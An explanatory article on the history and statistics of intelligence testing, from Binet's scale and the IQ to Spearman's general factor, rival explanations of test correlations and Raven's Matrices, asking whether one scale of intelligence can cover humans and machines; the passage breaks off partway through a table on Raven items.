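# What intelligence tests show about a single scale of intelligence for humans and machines

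## What intelligence tests measure and how they are scored

An intelligence test is a set of short problems that an examiner gives under fixed rules so that people's results can be compared. Since the early twentieth century, schools have used these tests to decide which children need special teaching, armies to sort recruits, and psychologists to study how people differ. The best-known score is the IQ, a single number with an average of 100.

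A single number invites a picture in which intelligence is one quantity, like height, and every mind has some amount of it: a small child a little, an average adult more, a genius more again. Much writing about the future of AI extends the picture to machines, which start near the bottom, climb past the average adult and the genius, and carry on. The picture combines four claims:

1. Differences in mental ability between people run mainly along one dimension.
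2. That dimension has a unit, so one can compare the gap between a slow and an average thinker with the gap between an average thinker and a brilliant one.
3. The same dimension and the same unit apply to machines.
4. The scale continues above the best humans.

Evidence for one of these does little to support the others. For instance, a dimension can exist without a unit. A race result that lists only the finishing places ranks every runner but doesn't give the distances between them.

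Testers also did not begin with an agreed definition of intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, cite a 1986 survey in which two dozen experts gave two dozen definitions. For testing purposes, they define human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to complete a new, standardized task with objectively correct answers, using perception and thought. For artificial intelligence, they keep the definition but replace perception and thought with computational algorithms. This choice of wording leaves open whether the scores of people and machines vary along the same dimension. Gignac and Szodorai concluded that AI systems had so far shown achievement and expertise more than intelligence, because their definition of intelligence requires tasks that are new to the system.

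### Binet's scale and mental age

In 1904 the French minister of public instruction appointed the psychologist Alfred Binet to a commission on slow learners in the schools of Paris. The commission needed a way to identify these children, which led to the first working intelligence test. Minton (1998), in his introduction to Binet's paper, describes how Binet and a young physician, Théodore Simon, tried out tasks on children aged two to twelve from schools, hospitals, orphanages and asylums. They kept thirty of the tasks, in rough order of difficulty.

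Binet's *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (1905) describes all thirty tasks. In the easiest, the examiner moves a lighted match in front of the child and watches whether the child's eyes follow it. In a slightly harder one, the child chooses between a piece of chocolate and a block of wood of about the same size. Later the child repeats three digits, puts five small boxes in order of weight, and draws the holes that will appear when the examiner unfolds a piece of cut paper. The last task is to explain the difference between esteem and affection. A session could last at most twenty minutes because children tired, so each task got about two minutes.

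Binet wanted to measure judgment rather than schooling. He gave the children nothing to read or write and paid special attention to absurd answers. He even invited them, by asking a child to point to a button on a table that had none. He believed that he had succeeded "in completely disregarding the acquired information of the subject", but his own notes make that hard to accept. He wrote that one task needs "an ample vocabulary". In another, children had to say how a poppy resembles blood, though some Parisian children had never seen a poppy.

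Binet was more careful about the question of a unit than many who came after him. He wrote that the scale does not, strictly speaking, measure intelligence, because "intellectual qualities are not superposable", meaning that they cannot be laid side by side and compared as lengths can. The scale ranked children, and for practical purposes the ranking could serve as a measure. He also denied that people at the same level have the same kind of mind. A severely disabled fifteen-year-old who is making his first attempts at speech differs from a three-year-old, since some of his faculties may be almost absent and others well developed. Binet thought the scale could be extended to adults to try to measure "talent and genius", but he left that for another time.

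In 1908 Binet and Simon rearranged the tasks by age. They put a task at the six-year level if at least 75 per cent of six-year-olds passed it, and a child who did as well as the average eight-year-old had a "mental level" of eight. American translators wrote "mental age" instead. According to Minton, that phrase implied an ordered developmental progression that Binet had not intended.

### The ratio IQ

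The American version that became dominant in the field was the Stanford-Binet, which Lewis Terman of Stanford University published in 1916. *The Stanford Revision of the Binet-Simon Scale*, by Terman, Lyman and colleagues, reports that the work took five years and covered 1,700 normal children, 200 "defective and superior" ones and more than 400 adults. Terman's manual, *The Measurement of Intelligence*, explains how an examiner calculated a mental age. The tasks were grouped by age. The examiner started just below the child's actual age, worked down until the child passed a whole group, then worked up until the child failed a whole group. Each task in the groups for ages three to ten was worth two months. A child who passed everything for age six, five of the six tasks for age seven, three for age eight, two for age nine and one for age ten had a mental age of seven years and ten months.

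Few children passed every task up to one point and failed every task beyond it. Terman attributed this scatter partly to uneven training and partly to "many different kinds of intelligence", with each child better endowed in some than in others. He described mental age as a kind of average, so two children with the same mental age could have passed quite different tasks. This matters when interpreting mental age as an amount of one thing.

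Terman then divided mental age by actual age and multiplied by 100, following a suggestion of the German psychologist William Stern. This is the ratio IQ:

IQ = 100 × (mental age ÷ actual age)

A ten-year-old with a mental age of 12 has an IQ of 120. So does a five-year-old with a mental age of six, although the first child is two years ahead and the second only one. Terman's manual reports the case of a professor's son aged ten and a half, who had a mental age of 14 and an IQ of 133. He had not gone to school until he was nine.

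The formula does not work for adults, because their actual age keeps rising and their test performance does not. Under Terman's system of credits, someone who passed every task through the "average adult" group had a mental age of sixteen and a half. The formula gives that person an IQ of 55 at thirty and 41 at forty, with no change in what he or she can do. Testers could use a fixed age in the teens as the divisor for all adults, but the quotient would then no longer compare people with others of their own age.

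The ratio IQ was also a problem for children. Mental growth comes in spurts and plateaus, so a ratio IQ of 130 might be rarer at one age than at another. Ruf (2003), in *Use of the SB5 in the Assessment of High Abilities*, a publisher's bulletin on the test's fifth edition, names this inconsistency as the main reason publishers dropped the ratio. An older edition, Form L-M, had kept it in an adjusted form, and clinicians who used that edition found far more very high scores than the official percentiles allowed. In a conversion table that Ruf reprints, an IQ of 145 on Form L-M corresponds to an IQ between 122 and 133 on the fifth edition. The famous figures near 200, such as the one people attach to Einstein, are presumably ratio IQs too.

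### IQ as a rank among people of the same age

The modern score is the deviation IQ. David Wechsler, an American psychologist, did the most to establish it. In 1939 he also published the first attempt at an intelligence scale specifically for adults, according to the *Wechsler, David* entry in an online bibliography of medical history.

Scoring depends on the standard deviation, the usual measure of how spread out a set of numbers is. It is calculated by squaring each score's distance from the average, averaging the squares, and taking the square root. When scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, about 68 per cent of people fall within one standard deviation of the average and about 95 per cent within two.

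To build a deviation IQ, the publisher gives the test to a large sample and ranks each person among others of the same age. It then finds the point on the normal curve that corresponds to that rank, and labels the curve so that the average is 100 and one standard deviation is 15 points. In symbols:

IQ = 100 + 15z

where z is the number of standard deviations above or below the average for that age. Someone who does better than 84 per cent of his age group gets 115. A score of 130 or more belongs to roughly one person in 44, and a score of 150 or more to about one in 2,300.

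An IQ score is therefore only a rank among people of the same age. The average five-year-old and the average adult both have an IQ of 100, though on the Stanford-Binet the five-year-old can just about define the word for a common fruit, while an average sixteen-year-old can solve a word problem about bringing the right amount of water in pint cans. In Ruf's case studies, six-year-old Marissa scored 136 in quantitative reasoning, with a performance that matched that of an average child of eleven years and four months. Eight-year-old Mary Ann did slightly better, matching an average child of eleven years and eight months, but scored 119 because she was compared with older children.

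Machines have no age group. Before anyone can give a machine a deviation IQ, they have to choose which people to rank it among, and the same set of answers would earn a high number among six-year-olds and a low one among adults. (The fifth edition also reports a change-sensitive score, which is an attempt to put all ages on one scale.)

### What the numbers allow

How much we can infer from a number depends on the kind of scale it comes from. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) gives the standard classification, which sorts scales by how far their numbers could be changed while the scale remains equally informative.

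| Scale | Everyday examples | What one can compare | Harmless changes to the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Places in a race, hardness of minerals | More and less | Any change that keeps the order |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius, calendar dates | Sizes of gaps | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant |
| Ratio | Length, weight, a count of eggs | "Twice as much" | Multiplying by a positive constant |

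For example, a day at 20°C is about 3.5 per cent hotter than a day at 10°C on the Kelvin scale, which starts at the absence of heat. The Celsius figures have a ratio of two to one only because that scale puts its zero at the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees, a ratio of about 1.4.

The ratio between an IQ of 150 and an IQ of 100 is meaningless because 100 is just the label that test publishers chose for the average. The Stanford-Binet scores its subtests on a scale with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. If the whole test used that scale, two people with these IQs would score 20 and 10, and one would seem "twice" as intelligent as the other. Measured in standard deviations from the average, they score 3.33 and 0, and the ratio does not exist. Nobody can fix this by moving the zero to the right place, because nobody knows where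 that is. Individual Psychometrics' *Variable Scale Types*, a chapter of an online textbook, points out that psychologists have no accepted account of what zero intelligence would look like.

The second claim depends on a harder question, whether IQ points are at least equal in size, like degrees. They look equal because the publisher fits the scores to a normal curve. The difference in reasoning power between the 99th percentile and the 99.9th might be enormous or tiny, and the curve would put 11 or 12 points between them either way. Stevens placed intelligence on ordinal scales "which try to approximate interval scales". A later version of his table, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists standard scores (which include the deviation IQ) under interval scales with a question mark.

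Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, argues that psychologists build instruments to estimate how much of an attribute someone has without first showing that the attribute comes in amounts. He thinks they adopted a special definition of measurement that drew attention away from that task. *Individual Psychometrics* concedes much of this. Statistical models can turn right and wrong answers into something close to an interval scale, but only if the underlying ability is quantitative. The textbook assumes "as an act of faith" that most psychological scales come close enough.

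Counting does not solve the problem when the count is an indirect measure of ability. A count of words has a true zero, so someone who knows 40,000 English words knows twice as many as someone who knows 20,000. But the first person does not necessarily have twice the verbal ability, because someone who knows no English words can still have verbal ability.

### What the tasks look like, and how they go together

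A typical item from Raven's Matrices, a widely used test of reasoning, shows a three-by-three grid of abstract figures with the bottom right one missing. The figures change by a rule along the rows and down the columns, such as gaining a line or making a quarter turn each time, and the person has to work out the rule and pick the missing figure from a handful of options. Vocabulary items are much simpler. The examiner asks what a word means, or the person picks the meaning of a word such as "ambiguous" from a printed list. In the current Stanford-Binet, an examiner gives one person at a time ten subtests, which test each of five areas (reasoning, knowledge, number, space and short-term memory) once with words and once largely without. The person might have to spot what is wrong with a picture, tap blocks in the same order as the examiner, or answer a question about direction after hearing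 a story about someone who walks one way and then turns left.

Psychologists sort such tasks using a distinction between fluid and crystallized ability that goes back to Raymond Cattell. Fluid ability is reasoning about new problems that need little prior knowledge, and Raven's Matrices is the usual example. Crystallized ability is acquired knowledge and skill, such as vocabulary. The two change differently with age. Ruf notes that general knowledge and vocabulary keep growing through much of adult life in most people, while working memory and spatial processing typically peak in early to middle adulthood. This is another reason mental age suits adults badly, since a woman of sixty may be near her best at one kind of task and well past it at another.

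Psychologists use correlation to find out whether people who do well at one kind of task also do well at another. They express each person's score on both tests in standard deviations from the average, multiply the two numbers together, and average the products over everyone. The result lies between −1 and +1. At +1 the scores rise together along a straight line, at 0 they have no straight-line relation, and at −1 one falls along a straight line as the other rises. Gignac and Szodorai cite a correlation of about 0.45 between overall intelligence and how much people typically engage in intellectual activity. At that correlation, people who are two standard deviations above average on one measure are, on average, about 0.9 standard deviations above average on the other.

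The first of the four claims rests on correlations between tests, which psychologists summarise with a single statistical dimension, the general factor. But a correlation does not depend on the level of the scores, so it would stay the same if everyone gained ten points on one of the tests or if every score doubled. Even if all the tests ranked people in the same order, that would not establish how far ahead anyone is.

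## Correlations between tests and the general factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. When a varied group of people takes a varied set of tests, the scores on every pair of tests correlate positively. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The results could have been different, because students who spend more time on algebra have less time for Latin, and so might be good at mathematics but poor at Latin.

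### Spearman's schoolchildren

The English psychologist Charles Spearman was the first to base a theory on these correlations. For *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (Spearman, 1904), he tested 24 children at a village school on how finely they could tell apart sounds, lights and weights. He also had three rankings of the same children, one for cleverness in school and two for common sense outside it. All nine correlations between a sensory test and a ranking were positive, with a low of 0.25 and an average of 0.38.

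At a preparatory school for boys, Spearman used examination results that he adjusted for age, a test of how well the boys could tell musical tones apart, and a ranking of their musical talent. His main figures come from the 22 of the 33 boys who were taking music lessons.

| Correlation with | Classics | French | English | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other three school subjects (average) | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
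| Telling tones apart | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Musical talent | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The order of the columns is almost the same in every row. Classics correlates most strongly with everything else, including music, and mathematics correlates most weakly. Spearman called this pattern a hierarchy, and a single common factor would produce it. If the tests share nothing but that factor, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings, where a test's loading is its correlation with the factor. For example, tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 have correlations of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.30 with a fourth test whose loading is 0.5. A fourth test with a different loading would change these correlations but not their order.

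Spearman went further, using a correction for errors of measurement. Errors pull correlations towards zero, so he divided each observed correlation by a figure for how consistent the two measures were:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(consistency of A × consistency of B)

In the village school, the rankings for intelligence correlated with one another at 0.55, and the tests of the senses correlated with one another at 0.25. Spearman divided the average correlation between the rankings and the tests, 0.38, by √(0.55 × 0.25), which gave about 1.0. He concluded that the different kinds of intelligence have the same thing in common as the senses do.

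Twenty-four children are a small sample for such a strong conclusion. If the tests of the senses had correlated at 0.45 instead of 0.25, Spearman's result would have been about 0.76, and chance can easily move a correlation that far in such a small group. Spearman put the likely error of the figures in the table at 0.01 to 0.03, but by the modern formula, a correlation of 0.5 among 22 people is compatible with a true value between about 0.1 and 0.76.

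His own data also contained an exception. The corrected correlation between two Latin exercises and two French ones was only 0.86, so each language involved something specific to it. He thought such specific elements were "vanishingly minute" and appeared only between very similar tasks. The next generation of researchers found that they were much larger.

### How much one dimension accounts for

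Factor analysis, which grew out of Spearman's work, accounts for many correlations by a few underlying dimensions. Principal component analysis, a simpler related method, finds the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. This sum is called the first component. Its share of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the usual measure of how much a general dimension accounts for.

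If all the tests correlate equally, one can work out the share by hand. Take k tests, each with a variance of 1, so that the total variance is k. Suppose every pair correlates at r. The best weights are then equal, and the first component has a variance of 1 + (k − 1)r. Its share is

(1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k

If four tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, the first principal component accounts for (1 + 3 × 0.5) ÷ 4, or 62.5 per cent, of the total variance in standardized scores. The other three components account for 12.5 per cent each.

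The first component's share of the variance can overstate how much the tests have in common. The formula gives a share of 25 per cent even for four tests that do not correlate at all, because the four components then split the variance equally. Factor analysis avoids this by counting only the variance that tests share. In the earlier example, where four tests correlate at 0.5, a single factor has a loading of √0.5 on each test and accounts for 50 per cent of the total variance.

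*A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits* (de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues, 2021) reports both figures for seven short tests from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The average correlation between the tests was 0.232. From this average, the formula predicts that the first component will account for about 34 per cent of the variance. It actually accounted for 35.8 per cent, while the general factor accounted for only 26.5 per cent.

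The general factor accounts for a larger share of the variance when the tests in a battery are longer and more reliable. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the first component's share in human batteries at 40 to 60 per cent, while de la Fuente and colleagues put the general factor's share at about 25 to 50 per cent. If the first component accounts for half the variance in a battery of twelve tests, the tests correlate at about 0.45 on average.

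The general factor is a strong dimension by the standards of psychology, and no other dimension is nearly as strong. But it leaves about half of the differences between people unexplained. If two tests correlate at 0.5 and the scores follow a normal curve, nearly a third of people have scores that differ by more than 15 IQ points, which is the gap between an average score and one well above average.

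If all the correlations between a set of tests are positive, it follows mathematically that the first component gives every test a positive weight, whatever the reason for the correlations. Finding a general component therefore adds little to the finding that the correlations are positive. The data do determine how large the component is and whether one general factor is enough to reproduce the pattern of correlations.

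### Thurstone's abilities and Carroll's three levels

One general factor did not fully explain the correlations between tests. In the 1930s Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, gave more than fifty tests to about 240 students. In 1938 he reported several "primary" abilities, including verbal comprehension, number, space, memory and reasoning, with no general factor above them.

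In factor analysis, the correlations determine how the tests lie in relation to one another, but not where to draw the axes, much as a map can show the same towns under a grid that runs north or north-east. Spearman put the first axis through the middle of all the tests. Thurstone turned the axes until each test had a high loading on as few of them as possible. With several factors, both sets of axes can reproduce the correlations equally well.

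Thurstone's students were also a select group. University admission excludes most people with low scores, which narrows the range of scores and weakens the correlations between tests. In more varied groups, the primary abilities correlated positively with one another, and a factor analysis of those correlations again produced a general factor.

John Carroll, an American psychologist, settled much of this dispute in 1993 by reanalysing more than 460 datasets from earlier studies. He first analysed the correlations between tests, which gave him narrow abilities such as spelling or memory span. He then analysed the correlations between those abilities, and repeated the process at each higher level. This produced three levels: many narrow abilities at the bottom, about eight broad ones in the middle (including fluid and crystallized ability), and one general factor at the top. Bryan (2020) notes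 that the broad abilities resemble Thurstone's primary ones. Researchers now count as many as 17 broad abilities.

Carroll's scheme includes both Spearman's general factor and Thurstone's separate abilities. The general factor in this scheme is fairly abstract, since it summarises correlations between abilities that themselves summarise correlations between tests. Carroll warned that the general factor found in any set of data depends partly on which tests were included.

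### Whether different tests give the same factor

Comparing test batteries from different publishers can show how much the general factor depends on the tests used. If the factor were just an average of whatever tests a publisher happened to include, two publishers' batteries might give different factors.

In *Just one g*, Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) compared the general factors from three test batteries in 436 adults, mostly twins raised apart and their spouses. Over a week, the participants took 42 tests, including defining words, matching rotated shapes and remembering lists of digits. The researchers extracted a general factor from each battery separately, and the three factors correlated with one another at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

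In the same data, loadings on the general factor vary widely between tests. The highest was 0.85, for a test about relationships in a family tree, followed by three vocabulary tests at 0.81 or 0.82. A test of tracing a path through a grid of dots had a loading of 0.31. The square of a test's loading is the share of variance in its scores that the general factor accounts for, which is 72 per cent for the family tree test and about 10 per cent for the dots test.

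Johnson and colleagues estimate the general factor's overall share at perhaps half, and they warn against treating the rest as random error. Much of what the general factor did not explain in one battery correlated with what it did not explain in another, and random errors would not correlate in this way. A model without the broad abilities between the general factor and the individual tests also fitted the data clearly worse.

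Johnson and other colleagues repeated the exercise in *Still just 1 g* (2008), using five test batteries taken by 500 Dutch seamen. The batteries emphasised perception and dexterity and had few verbal tests. Most correlations between the batteries' general factors were 0.95 or higher. The exceptions, the lowest of which was 0.77, all involved a battery of just four very similar reasoning tasks with abstract figures, which was too narrow a set to measure a general factor well.

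Studies of children have found broadly similar results. Floyd (2013), in *Are the General Factors From Different Child And Adolescent Intelligence Tests the Same?*, found strong correlations between the general factors of six intelligence tests, though in samples of only 83 to 200. Kaufman and colleagues (2012) compared the general factor in intelligence tests with the one in tests of school achievement. The two correlated at 0.83 on average, which is high but well below the correlation of 1 expected if they were identical.

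Most of this evidence comes from Europe and North America. *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* (Warne and Burningham, 2019) tested whether the pattern holds elsewhere, using 97 samples from 31 countries, with 52,340 people in all. Seventy-one samples gave a single factor straight away. Of the other 26, 23 gave several factors with a single general factor above them. The first factor accounted for 45.9 per cent of the variance on average.

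*A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* (Pluck and Cerone, 2021) reports on 217 adults in Ecuador who took 11 cognitive tests. All 55 correlations between pairs of tests were positive. A single factor emerged, and tests of word knowledge had particularly high loadings on it.

These results make it hard to dismiss the positive manifold as a product of Western schooling or of one publisher's choice of puzzles. But Fradera (2018) points out in *New cross-cultural analysis suggests that "general intelligence" is a human universal* that finding one factor in each country does not prove that it is the same factor. The results also cannot be used to rank countries, a caution from Warne and Burningham that is quoted in an annotation on Hypothesis (2019), a site for commenting on web pages. Ranking countries would require measurement invariance, which means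 that a test relates to the underlying ability in the same way in every group.

### Four explanations

Krakauer separates two meanings of g. One is the statistical regularity in test scores, which hardly anyone disputes. The other is a single capacity in the mind or brain that causes the regularity, but the regularity could arise in at least three ways without such a capacity.

Spearman attributed the correlations between tests to a common cause. He proposed that people differ in the amount of some general resource, which every mental task uses to some degree. He suggested that this resource was mental energy. Later candidates include the speed or efficiency of nerve cells and a network at the front and sides of the brain. On this account, tests correlate because performance on all of them depends partly on the same resource. Among people with the same amount of it, any remaining correlations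 would come from narrower abilities that some tests share.

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that sampling can produce the same correlations without a general resource. Suppose the mind contains many small, independent elements, and each test draws on a random selection of them. A person's score is the sum of the elements that the test uses. If two tests each draw on half of the pool, then on average half of the elements in one test also appear in the other, and this overlap makes the scores correlate at 0.5.

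More generally, if one test draws on a fraction p of the pool and another on a fraction q, their expected correlation is √(p × q). This equals √p × √q, which has the same form that Spearman derived from a single common factor. A test's loading is the square root of the fraction of the pool that it uses. The hierarchy in Spearman's table therefore fits Thomson's account as well as it fits Spearman's.

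Sampling theory can also explain why different test batteries give the same general factor. In this theory, the factor represents the total of the mental elements that tests draw on. Any large and varied battery will cover most of those elements, whichever tests it includes. Johnson and colleagues showed that psychologists can measure g consistently, but not that g is a single thing.

**Mutualism.** Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, propose that abilities start out independent and become correlated because they help one another grow. A child with a good memory learns words faster, and a child who knows more words can follow more complicated explanations. The model borrows its equation from ecology, where it describes species that benefit from each other:

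dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of one mental process, aᵢ is how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is the limit that it would reach alone, which depends on the person's genes and surroundings. Mᵢⱼ is how much process j helps process i. The first half of the equation describes growth that levels off at the limit, and the second half adds the help from all the other processes. Growth stops when

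xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each process ends up above its own limit by an amount that depends on the rest.

If two processes help each other equally, with strength m, and their limits are independent and equally variable, their final levels correlate at 2m ÷ (1 + m²) across people. An m of 0.27 is enough for a correlation of 0.5. The adult scores then show a general factor, although there was none at the start.

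**Process overlap.** Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, keep Thomson's idea that tests overlap but distinguish two kinds of process. They propose that a test uses processes specific to its material, such as words or shapes, and executive processes, which hold information in mind and keep attention on the task. Executive processes are used in many more tests than any specific process is, so they produce correlations across the whole battery. Burgoyne and colleagues (2022) explain that tests of the same kind form clusters because they also share specific processes.

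Executive processes can also act as a bottleneck in process overlap theory, because a person must succeed at each kind of process. In Thomson's account, the score is a sum, so strength in one element makes up for weakness in another. Suppose someone has a 50 per cent chance of keeping all the rules of a puzzle in mind and a 90 per cent chance of handling its shapes. If process overlap theory is right and the two chances are independent, the chance of solving the puzzle is 45 per cent, and perfect handling of shapes would raise it only to 50 per cent.

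Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that IQ is an index of many specific abilities, much as a cost-of-living index summarises the prices of bread, rent and fuel. A cost-of-living index can be very useful, but it does not cause the prices. Psychologists call such a summary formative. They call a factor reflective if it causes the scores, as a fever causes high readings on several thermometers.

Some defenders of g see less of a conflict here. *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016) is one such reply. This view has some merit, because a small set of executive processes that limits performance on almost all tasks is fairly close to a general resource. But Kovacs and Conway propose several processes, and a person can be strong in one and weak in another.

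### Evidence that might decide between them

*Correlations at high ability.* Tests correlate less strongly among high scorers than among low scorers. Arthur Jensen, a prominent defender of g, describes this in passages of his book that the blogger menghu reproduces in *The g Factor*. Jensen writes that g accounts for less of the variance in the upper half of the IQ range than in the lower half, although both halves have the same range of scores and the same variance.

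Process overlap theory most directly explains why test scores correlate more strongly among people of lower ability. Weak executive processes lower a person's scores on nearly every test. Once those processes are strong enough, they no longer limit performance, and the scores depend on specific strengths. Common-cause theories can explain the pattern if, as Spearman thought, a shortage of the general resource affects everything while a surplus brings diminishing returns. The simplest versions of sampling and mutualism have more trouble, because their correlations depend on how much the tests overlap or how strongly the processes strengthen each other, regardless of ability. Their supporters have to add the assumption that this overlap or mutual strengthening differs between people.

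The pattern weakens the case for a single scale, whichever explanation is right. If g accounts for less of the variation in test scores among able people, a single number describes their abilities less well, and comparisons with machines use these people to mark the top of the human range.

People who practise a memory or reasoning task for weeks usually get much better at that task and little or no better at unrelated ones. This at first seems to count against every account in which abilities share parts or help one another. For example, if two of Thomson's tests each use half of the pool, and practice improves every element behind the first test equally, the second test should show half of the gain.

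Under mutualism, the expected spillover from one process to another depends on the number of processes. With two processes that correlate at 0.5, raising the limit of one should raise the other by about 27 per cent of the first one's gain. With a hundred processes that all help each other equally and correlate at 0.5, the spillover to any single process is about 8 per cent. An ordinary training study could easily miss an effect that small.

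Defenders of the other three accounts can say that practice teaches tricks for one task, such as grouping digits into familiar dates, without changing the shared elements, the executive processes or the general resource. They may well be right, but then the training studies don't favour any account over the others. Learning more would require changing the supposed cause itself and then seeing which test scores change.

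*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* provides some direct support for mutualism. It covers 784 people aged 14 to 25, 563 of whom took vocabulary and reasoning tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Of the three models of development it compares, the one in which each ability helps the other grow did best. People who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and better reasoners gained more vocabulary. However, the study measured only two abilities on two occasions, and a good school could have produced both gains.

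The largest body of data comes from genetics. De la Fuente and colleagues used the seven UK Biobank tests, each taken by between 11,263 and 331,679 people. They estimated the genetic correlation between each pair of tests, which measures how far the same genetic differences go with higher scores on both. These correlations were also all positive, and they averaged 0.53, more than twice the average correlation between the scores themselves.

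A general genetic factor accounted for 58.4 per cent of the genetic variance in the seven tests. For individual tests, the share ranged from 95 per cent, for connecting numbers and letters in alternating order, to 9 per cent, for reaction time. The researchers found 30 places in the genome associated with the general factor, and 24 where the pattern across the tests did not fit an effect acting through that factor. Three places were in both groups, and the researchers regard these as probable false positives for the general factor.

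It is tempting to read this as proof of a common cause, since genes come before test scores. But each rival has a reply:

- In Thomson's account, a gene may affect many small elements, or one element that many tests use, so tests that overlap will also share genes.
- Under mutualism, a gene that raises the limit of one process ends up raising the others through years of mutual help, and then correlates with all of them.
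- In process overlap theory, the genes may affect several executive processes, each of which matters for many tests.

De la Fuente and colleagues accept that their results cannot establish what causes the positive manifold. The results do narrow the possible explanations, which must now account for both wide genetic overlap and large differences between tests. All participants were of European ancestry and lived in the United Kingdom, so the figures may not apply to other populations.

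The evidence does not favour any one of the four accounts, and all four can be partly true at once. For example, genes might influence a few executive processes that many tests draw on and that help other abilities grow.

### Whether there is more than one g

*More than "just 1 g"?* (Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model that combines two kinds of general factor. It starts from a puzzle in Carroll's hierarchy and reanalyses 66 tests from six batteries, using data on 3,927 children and adolescents. Among the broad abilities, fluid ability was practically identical to g, with a loading of 0.99, while crystallized ability had a loading of 0.81. Among single tests, however, those of crystallized ability had the higher average loading on g, at 0.71 compared with 0.66 for tests of fluid ability.

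Sarraf and colleagues explain this by proposing two kinds of g. A reflective g underlies fluid ability and causes test scores, while a formative g builds up from the tests of knowledge. They also report that the knowledge tests formed a denser network, with 97 per cent of possible connections against 55 per cent for the fluid tests. In four sets of genetic data, they found that direct genetic effects were on average stronger on the knowledge tests by 0.04 on the model's scale, though one of the four had no detectable difference.

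A single g can also produce the puzzle. In a hierarchy, a test's loading on g is roughly its loading on its broad ability times that ability's loading on g. Dividing each test's g loading by its broad ability's g loading gives loadings of about 0.88 for the knowledge tests on crystallized ability and about 0.67 for the fluid tests on fluid ability. Knowledge tests therefore correlate more strongly with one another than reasoning tests do. People who know many words also tend to know many facts, whereas two reasoning tasks may need quite different methods. The dense network largely follows from these same correlations, so it adds little independent support. The remaining evidence is the genetic difference, which is small and varies a lot between the data sets.

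There is little evidence so far for two separate general factors. The proposal is still a useful reminder that which tests measure g best depends on whether one asks about broad abilities or single tests.

### Differences between people and quantities inside a person

All these results concern differences within a group. Suppose everyone in a town had the same brain and the same upbringing. Their test scores would differ only by chance, so the correlations would disappear and a psychologist would find no general factor, even if they all thought well.

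For the same reason, an ability that everybody has equally contributes nothing to g, however important it is. Nearly all adults can follow a conversation or find their way across a crowded room. Both take a great deal of mental processing, but adults differ too little in these abilities for that processing to affect the correlations much.

A pattern across people can even be the opposite of the pattern within each person. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones, because practice improves both speed and accuracy. But a typist who tries to go faster makes more mistakes. A researcher who had data only on differences between typists would wrongly conclude that speeding up reduces mistakes.

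The fact that people differ along a general dimension does not by itself show that each person contains an amount of general intelligence. That would follow if the common-cause account were right and the cause were a single resource that each person has more or less of. Under the other three accounts, a person has many elements, growing abilities or executive processes, and g summarizes how these vary across a population. Two people with the same g can then have quite different minds, as Terman found with children of the same mental age.

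The correlations also hold only for the kind of population that produced them. In Johnson and colleagues' data, a calculation test had a loading of 0.75 on g and a multiple-choice vocabulary test had a loading of 0.82, so through g alone the two should correlate at about 0.6. People who calculate well therefore tend to have large vocabularies. A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any of the 436 adults in that study but has no vocabulary. AI systems may also have a general factor, and Krakauer reports one, but it would have to come from correlations among AI systems rather than among people.

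## Raven's Matrices and the claim of culture-fair testing

Correlations between tests show that people differ along a general dimension, called g, but every test also measures skills specific to it. A test that measured only g, and measured it equally well in people from anywhere, would be the obvious candidate for a scale that fits everyone. Many psychologists have hoped that Raven's Progressive Matrices is that test. Some have claimed that it is a nearly pure measure of g, and others have called it culture-fair, meaning that a person's language, schooling and background don't affect the score.

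### How the test works

The British psychologist John Raven, a student of Spearman, developed the matrices with the geneticist Lionel Penrose in 1936. Spearman never defined g precisely, but he thought it involved "the eduction of relations", or working out how things are related. Raven wanted items that required this and as little else as possible. People answer by pointing to or marking a figure, so examiners can use the test with young children, patients who have trouble speaking, and people with whom they share no language.

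The Standard form has 60 items in five sets of twelve, and each set starts easy and gets harder. The Coloured form, for young children and people who would find the Standard form too hard, has 36 easier items. The Advanced form, for able adults, has 12 items that often serve as practice and 36 harder ones. Every item has six or eight possible answers.

Carpenter and two colleagues describe an item much like one of the easiest in the main part of the Advanced form, in Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*. The top row of the grid shows a diamond, a square and a triangle, each with lines through it. The lines are vertical in the top row, horizontal in the middle row and slanted in the bottom row, and they can be dark, striped or clear. The bottom row has a triangle, a diamond and an empty cell. Three rules give the answer:

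1. Every row contains one diamond, one square and one triangle, so the missing shape is a square.
2. Every row contains dark, striped and clear lines once each, and the bottom row still lacks the dark ones.
3. The lines keep the same direction along a row, so the missing ones slant.

The answer is a square with dark slanted lines. Three of the eight options contain a square, so someone who stops after the first rule still has to guess.

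### What makes an item hard

Carpenter and colleagues found that five types of rule covered almost all the items in the Advanced form.

| Rule | What happens along a row |
|---|---|
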